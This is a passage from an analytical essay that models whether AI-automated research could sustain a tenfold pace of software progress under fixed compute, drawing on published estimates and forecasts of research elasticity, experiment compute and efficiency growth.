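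The lab must also eventually apply what it learns from small tests to a full-size run. Suppose its largest run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days. A test with a thousandth of that compute takes 100 chips for 90 days. After five OOMs of software progress, training an equally capable test model takes one chip about two hours, a hundred-millionth of the full run's compute. The lab would have to trust results from runs that small, or check them in larger runs and give up much of the saving. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithms that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, and the compute gap between these tests and the full run would be far wider than the gap between those two models.

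The truth is probably between the two extremes. Suppose a tenfold gain in software allows 10^m times as many useful tests, so m is 1 if tests stay at a fixed capability and 0 if they grow with the frontier. In the earlier example, where each OOM of progress takes three times as many experiments as the last, an m of about 0.5 keeps the pace steady. Davidson and Houlden's central values imply that improvements get harder to find much faster than in that example. With those values and a σ below 1, the loop sustains itself only if m is above about 0.83, meaning each tenfold gain in software allows nearly seven times as many useful tests.

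### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

Without the separate fleet that Aschenbrenner assumes, a lab must divide its research chips between automated researchers and experiments. If it uses a share s of them to run researchers, a share 1 − s is left for experiments.

Let n be the amount of labour, as a multiple of today's, that the lab would have if every research chip ran automated researchers. With α at 0.5, the split that makes research fastest is

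s / (1 − s) = n^(σ−1)

The table compares this split with a lab that has separate chips for its researchers. It uses the 900-fold increase in labour from Davidson and Houlden's forecast and the millionfold increase from Aschenbrenner's essay.

| σ | n | Best share for researchers | Speed-up with shared chips | Speed-up with separate chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 900 | 12% | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
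| 1 | 900 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |

If σ is low, extra AI researchers soon add little, so a sensible lab runs few of them and keeps most of its chips for experiments. If σ is 1, the lab gives up half of its experiments but gains far more from the added researchers. In these examples, sharing chips between researchers and experiments reduces the speed-up by at most half. When σ is below 1, the two also compete less for chips as software improves, because the lab can run all the researchers it needs on a smaller share of them.

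A lab can still split its chips badly. At σ = 0.7 and a millionfold n, using half of them for researchers would reduce the speed-up from 4.8 to 2.5. Real labs are quickly moving towards more inference. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started below 1 per cent, but OpenAI didn't say where it ended. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on any lab's spending on inference for research, and they ask companies to publish them.

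Developers reduce the compute needed to run models by training smaller ones for longer, or by training them on the output of larger ones. Tadepalli cites estimates that saving one OOM of inference compute in this way takes one to two OOMs of extra training compute. That is usually worthwhile for a company with millions of customers, but a lab with a fixed number of chips would have to take the extra training compute from its experiments or its final runs.

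### How fast efficiency rises

Published rates of efficiency progress range from almost nothing to several hundredfold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

| What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | Tadepalli |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | Tadepalli |
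| Training an image-recognition model to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 | Tadepalli |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1-fold | – | Tadepalli |
| Training a language model to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | – | Cunningham and colleagues |
| All software progress, including post-training | 3.5-fold or 10-fold | – | Cunningham and colleagues |
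| Price of a fixed level of performance | 9- to 900-fold | – | Tadepalli |

The price figures are the least useful here because they also reflect better hardware, changes in what sellers charge, and savings that developers achieved through extra training. Once researchers remove these effects, inference efficiency improves about threefold a year, close to the rate for pretraining and to Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs. But that estimate comes from prices for a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

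The gap between the two estimates for all software progress compounds each year. Over four years, a rate of 3.5-fold a year gives a 150-fold gain, while tenfold a year gives 10,000-fold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody outside the labs knows the training compute of recent models with any confidence, so newer progress is especially hard to measure.

How far efficiency gains stretch the experiment budget depends on how quickly the compute needed to train small test models falls. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's results as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. On these figures, m is about 0.44, so by the time frontier training becomes ten times more efficient, the compute needed for a small test of fixed capability falls only 2.8-fold. That is just short of the threefold reduction needed in the earlier example and far short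 of the nearly sevenfold reduction that Davidson and Houlden's values require.

The figure for GPT-2 suggests otherwise. The training time needed to reach its level fell 700-fold in seven years, about the same yearly rate as at the frontier, which would put m near 1. GPT-2 was much larger than the models in Gundlach's experiments, so each result could be right for models of that size. In that case, the third reply works well for medium-sized tests but poorly for the tiny ones that labs run most often.

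### How strong the loop is

Several recent studies estimate whether better software alone could keep AI research accelerating. The tenfold claim doesn't require continued acceleration, but a tenfold pace is harder to sustain if each round of software improvements contributes less to the next.

Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Because the tasks complement each other, capability and efficiency both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do remain a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

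The efficiency condition compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, giving half of the weight to the table's estimate for inference and a sixth to each of the three estimates below it. Research staff at the leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year over a partly different period. The logarithm of the first rate is 1.07 times that of the second, just above the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio is 0.45 to 2.52. The same ratio for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli bases the capability ratio on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, combined with data on how long different tasks take people.

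Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with random inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are firmer evidence that the outcome depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

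This model includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers. Tadepalli states that it leaves out experiment compute, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49 per cent figure therefore applies to a case where experiments need no compute or never hold research back.

Figures in Tadepalli's appendix allow a rough correction. Ho and Whitfill's weights, which favour experiment compute, raise the growth of research input from 0.86 to 1.15 on the logarithmic scale and so lower the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80. If software also multiplies experiments, as the commenter argued, past research input grew faster still, and the ratio falls to about 0.52. For the loop to sustain itself, efficiency would have to rise about 30-fold a year with these weights, or about ninefold with equal weights for compute and labour. The highest estimate for all software progress, tenfold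 a year, would be enough only with equal weights.

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, use a broader measure of research effort that includes people, inference compute and experiment compute. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition multiplies three effects:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

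They put the first at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. They put the third at 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and index scores. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual effect, they spread the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9 per cent per point, which they consider too high. To meet the condition over those 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by about eleven. Anthropic's own estimate for the company as a whole, a less than twofold speed-up, would imply at most about 4 per cent per point.

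The study holds the physical quantity of chips fixed when it tests for acceleration, so better software doesn't enlarge the experiment budget. The 9 per cent also doesn't measure how the effect of AI would change if experiments became scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues expect scarcer experiments to reduce the effect, but they also think the effect has been rising as models improve. The 9 per cent is an average over the period since February 2025, and the latest models may well have added more per point than the earlier ones.

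Another formula from Cunningham and colleagues connects the loop to the competition for chips. If labs spend their money efficiently, the effect of one index point on research effort equals inference's share of R&D spending multiplied by the percentage increase in copies of the old model that the point is worth. They estimate that increase at 15 to 30 per cent. To reach the threshold of 15 per cent, inference would have to make up about half of all R&D spending at the upper estimate, and all of it at the lower, which would leave nothing for experiments or staff. They acknowledge that their estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. The true value is higher if a cleverer model can make discoveries that no number of weaker copies could.

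Two of the nine, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, later called the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR. They list experiments among the possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is more pessimistic, estimating in a September 2026 guest essay on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, a loop that weak would mean that the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6, which is compatible with Anthropic's own estimate.

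Naam opens with evidence that is mostly about the reliability of agents rather than chips. He notes that OpenAI's agents finished only 86 per cent of research tasks of under 15 minutes without help. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark scores suggest that a model of that strength would reach that rate on tasks of about four hours. This is a good reason to think that today's loop is weak, but it would no longer apply to AI systems that could do a researcher's whole job.

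## How much of the tenfold claim survives a fixed budget

The tenfold claim is that research goes ten times as fast once AI systems do all of it, and that a year of such research adds 5 OOMs of software efficiency. The second part follows from the first only if the pace holds for the whole year.

The calculation below takes a starting speed, follows it through a year, and then adds a gain for better use of compute. It uses formulas and estimates already introduced, but does not come from a published forecast. Several inputs are guesses, so the results are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting a number.

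### The speed at the start

With equal weights for labour and compute and a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), a thousandfold increase in labour gives a tenfold speed-up, and Aschenbrenner's millionfold increase gives a 24-fold one. At a ρ of −0.4 (a σ of 0.71), the speed-ups are only about 5-fold and 5.6-fold, so the second thousandfold increase in labour adds almost nothing.

The smaller increase is more relevant than it looks because some work would be duplicated. Davidson and Houlden's discount for duplication would reduce a millionfold increase made up entirely of extra copies to about 4,000-fold. The discount doesn't apply to faster thinking, so the right figure is somewhere between 4,000-fold and a millionfold.

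The weights of labour and compute matter nearly as much as σ. The table keeps ρ at −0.2, the low end of Davidson's preferred range in Forethought's note, and varies the compute weight α. The last column gives the σ at which the ceiling is exactly ten.

| Compute weight α | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling | σ needed for a ceiling of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41 | 207 | about 410 | 0.66 |
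| 0.5 | 10 | 24 | 32 | 0.77 |
| 0.67 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.89 |

Raising α from 0.3 to 0.75 lowers the ceiling about a hundredfold. Ho and Whitfill's critique gives compute two thirds of the weight, and at this ρ, even unlimited labour would then fall short of a tenfold speed-up. If labs divide their budgets sensibly, their heavy spending on chips also suggests an α above a half. But if labs are shorter of good researchers than of chips today, α is lower and the ceiling is much higher. Nobody has measured α well enough to choose between these rows.

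### From a tenfold pace to a year's total

Suppose a lab does start at ten times today's pace. The old trend of 0.5 OOMs a year came from growing research teams and chip supplies, which made up for improvements getting harder to find. A lab with a fixed experiment budget and more researchers than it can use has no such growth to offset the increasing difficulty.

If research input stays constant after the initial jump, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(−β), where S is the level of software, starting at 1, and β is the difficulty exponent. Adding up the growth over one year gives

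OOMs in the first year = log₁₀(1 + 1.15 · β · p) / β

where p is the starting pace as a multiple of today's. The 1.15 is the old trend of 0.5 OOMs a year written as a continuous growth rate (0.5 times the natural logarithm of 10). As β approaches zero, the result approaches 0.5p, which is 5 OOMs for a tenfold start.

| β | Time to the first OOM | OOMs in the year | Pace at the end of the year (today = 1) | Starting pace needed for 5 OOMs |
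|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 weeks | 5.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 13 weeks | 2.6 | 3.0 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 20 weeks | 1.7 | 1.5 | about 550 |
| 1 | 41 weeks | 1.1 | 0.8 | about 87,000 |

With a β of 1, the lab ends the year progressing more slowly than labs do today. Ten times the research effort for one year achieves what today's effort would achieve in ten years if no lab added staff or chips, but a decade on the old trend includes growth in both. At a β of 0.5, research input has to become about 300 times as effective over that decade to keep the pace steady.

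The earlier example, in which every OOM takes three times as many experiments as the last, corresponds to a β of just under 0.5. That example gave a little over two OOMs in the year because the difficulty rose only when a new OOM began, whereas here it also rises within each OOM.

We can roughly estimate β from past growth rates. If progress was steady, research input grew just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so β equals λ (the discount for duplicated work) times the growth rate of research input, divided by the growth rate of software. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and equal weights for compute and labour, input grew almost as fast as software, so β is near 1 without the discount and near 0.6 with Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's own central value for β is only 0.25, largely because they use a broader measure of software progress. A tenfold start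 yields 2.4 OOMs in a year if β is 0.25 and 1.5 OOMs if β is 0.6.

### When better software pays for the next improvement

The calculation so far assumes that research input stays flat all year. In practice, better software would raise it, by reducing the compute each experiment needs or by making the researchers better at choosing experiments. Let f be the share of the rising difficulty that these gains offset. The formula still applies, with β(1 − f) in place of β. The table again assumes a tenfold start and gives the OOMs gained in a year.

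| β | Nothing offset | Half offset | Four fifths offset | All offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The tenfold claim requires the case in the last column. If f is above 1, progress speeds up during the year and the total exceeds five. But f must be very close to 1 for the total to reach five, and an offset of four fifths still loses between a fifth and a half of it.

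Reducing the compute each experiment needs would probably not be enough to support the tenfold claim. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results imply that a tenfold gain in frontier efficiency cuts the compute for a small test by a factor of only 2.8. If labour is so abundant that only experiments limit progress, Davidson and Houlden's central values, corrected for the help that efficiency gains gave researchers in the past, give an f of about 0.7 and 3.2 OOMs of progress in the year. With β estimated from past growth rates instead, f is under 0.4 and the year yields 1.7 OOMs. Even if the compute needed for experiments fell as fast as the compute needed for frontier training, this second total would rise only to 2.2 OOMs.

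More favourable estimates of the feedback exist, but they leave more out. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency amounts to an f of 1.07, which is just enough for the full five OOMs, but the model assumes that experiments never run short.

### Adding better use of compute

Automated researchers might also learn more from each experiment than people do, from the first day. If they learn B times as much from each unit of compute, the lab behaves as if it had B times its experiment budget:

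Y = [α · B^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As before, B leaves out savings that come from spending more labour on each experiment, because σ already covers those.

The next table uses a millionfold increase in labour, equal weights and a β of 0.5. It leaves out the extra labour that better software supplies during the year, which adds little when there are already this many researchers.

| σ | Learning per unit of compute (B) | Starting pace | OOMs in a year, nothing offset | OOMs in a year, four fifths offset |
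|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.71 | 3 | 17 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.71 | 10 | 55 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 24 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 66 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.83 | 10 | about 200 | 4.1 | 14 |

A tenfold starting pace is not very demanding. At a σ of 0.83, it requires no improvement in the use of compute. At 0.71, close to the figure from manufacturing, it requires a B of 1.8, and at 0.5 it requires a B of 5. OpenAI researchers' answers about their coding agents imply a B of 1.4, which would give an about eightfold starting pace at a σ of 0.71, though some of that 1.4 surely comes from labour substituting for compute.

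Without any offset, no row of the table reaches five OOMs in a year, not even the one that starts 200 times as fast as today. With four fifths of the difficulty offset, the lab must start about 19 times as fast as today, and four of the nine rows start more slowly than that. The dispute over σ has therefore received too much attention relative to the question of how far better software makes further research easier. A high σ lets the lab start fast, but past some point extra speed mostly uses up the easy improvements sooner.

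Aschenbrenner's colleagues estimated a 3-to-10-fold saving. If all of it counted towards B, it would be enough for a tenfold start at most values of σ in the debate, but much of it doesn't count because it comes from careful checking. A one-time saving at the start raises p without changing f, so to sustain the pace, automated researchers have to keep getting better at learning from experiments throughout the year.

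### Forecasts that include experiment compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) centres its forecast on continuing improvement of this kind. The model it replaced, which the group built for the AI 2027 scenario, treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experiment compute accounted for about one year of the roughly five-year delay in the group's median date for a superhuman coder.

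The new model combines coding labour and experiment compute with the same kind of formula as above. The median ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87, inside Davidson's range. The forecasters' 90 per cent interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times, which includes both a compute bottleneck that rules out the tenfold claim and one that hardly matters. They also discount extra compute, because running more experiments at once brings diminishing returns.

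They then multiply the result by research judgement, which they call taste. Better judgement raises the value of every experiment, so it has the same effect as B, except that judgement improves as the AI systems do. Coding gains matter less and less once experiments are scarce. With compute fixed, only better judgement can then keep research accelerating, and it will if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

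In December 2025 this happened in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case it did not, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI took 20 per cent longer than the one before. That corresponds to an f of about 0.79, since each doubling takes 2^(1/f − 1) times as long as the last. With a tenfold start and a β of 0.5, the year would yield about 3.3 OOMs.

In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised his estimates of how fast AI judgement improves and of how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one (now 4 times as much, up from 3.7). On their own, these revisions would raise f to about 0.92 and the year's total to about 4.1 OOMs. They rest on preliminary results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement. But the evaluation used tasks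 whose answers the testers could verify, and agents have done much better on such tasks than on open-ended research.

The other change slows the forecast by making the model simulate the training run that a lab needs before software gains can produce a better AI system. This lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff (the period between automated research and superintelligence). The AI Futures Project admits that it overlooked this step until recently and may have missed similar ones. One of the three forecasters therefore added a one-in-four chance that some unknown delay makes the takeoff last at least six months.

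The group's headline probabilities can't settle the tenfold claim, because the lab in its model keeps getting more chips and because they cover a different stretch of progress. In December, with Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding in less than a year. He raised this to 30 per cent, partly because a lab with vast amounts of labour could move to research that needs less compute. The August forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, without pauses or government limits.

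METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman judgement, and assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 and AI efficiency rises by 3 to 7 OOMs. The old trend of 0.5 OOMs a year would give about 4.5 OOMs over the nine years to 2035. So even a thousandfold increase in research output may leave total progress close to the trend if most of the increase goes into overcoming rising difficulty.

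Davidson and Houlden's fixed-compute forecast for Forethought has a median of a little over 3 OOMs in the first year, close to the 3.3 OOMs from the December version of the AI Futures Model. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both forecasts draw on small surveys of AI researchers and on the judgement of people who know each other's work.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation starts from a trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, but labs achieved this rate while their training runs were growing. The evidence on fixed-size training runs suggested 2 to 3 OOMs in ten years, or about 0.25 a year. At that rate, a tenfold start and a β of 0.5 yield only 1.2 OOMs, and offsetting all of the difficulty brings the total to 2.5. The slower rate is probably the most serious reason to think the tables are too generous, although nobody has measured it for frontier models of a fixed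 size.

Progress before full automation also makes later improvements harder to find. On Aschenbrenner's slower path, AI assistance has already brought forward 1.25 to 1.5 OOMs of improvements by the time the tenfold stage begins. At a β of 0.5, and if nothing offsets the added difficulty, the next improvements are four to six times as hard to find. He measures the tenfold speed-up against what human researchers could do at that point, so it would be only about twice today's pace.

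A growing supply of chips would help, but not enough to change the conclusion. If experiment compute grew steadily to four times its starting level during the year, the middle case without any offset would rise from 1.7 OOMs to at most 2.3, counting only the extra software progress.

The formulas also hold σ and α constant as the lab's labour grows. They would understate progress if the lab moved to research that needs little compute, as Davidson suggests, and overstate it if progress were limited by experiments that have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

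Fourteen OOMs in a year would also exceed Davidson and Houlden's central guess for how much further software can improve, and progress should slow well before it reaches such a limit. Forethought warns that smooth models of this kind also leave out extreme outcomes, since superhuman researchers might find an entirely new way of building AI, or the current approach might stop yielding gains soon after those researchers arrive.
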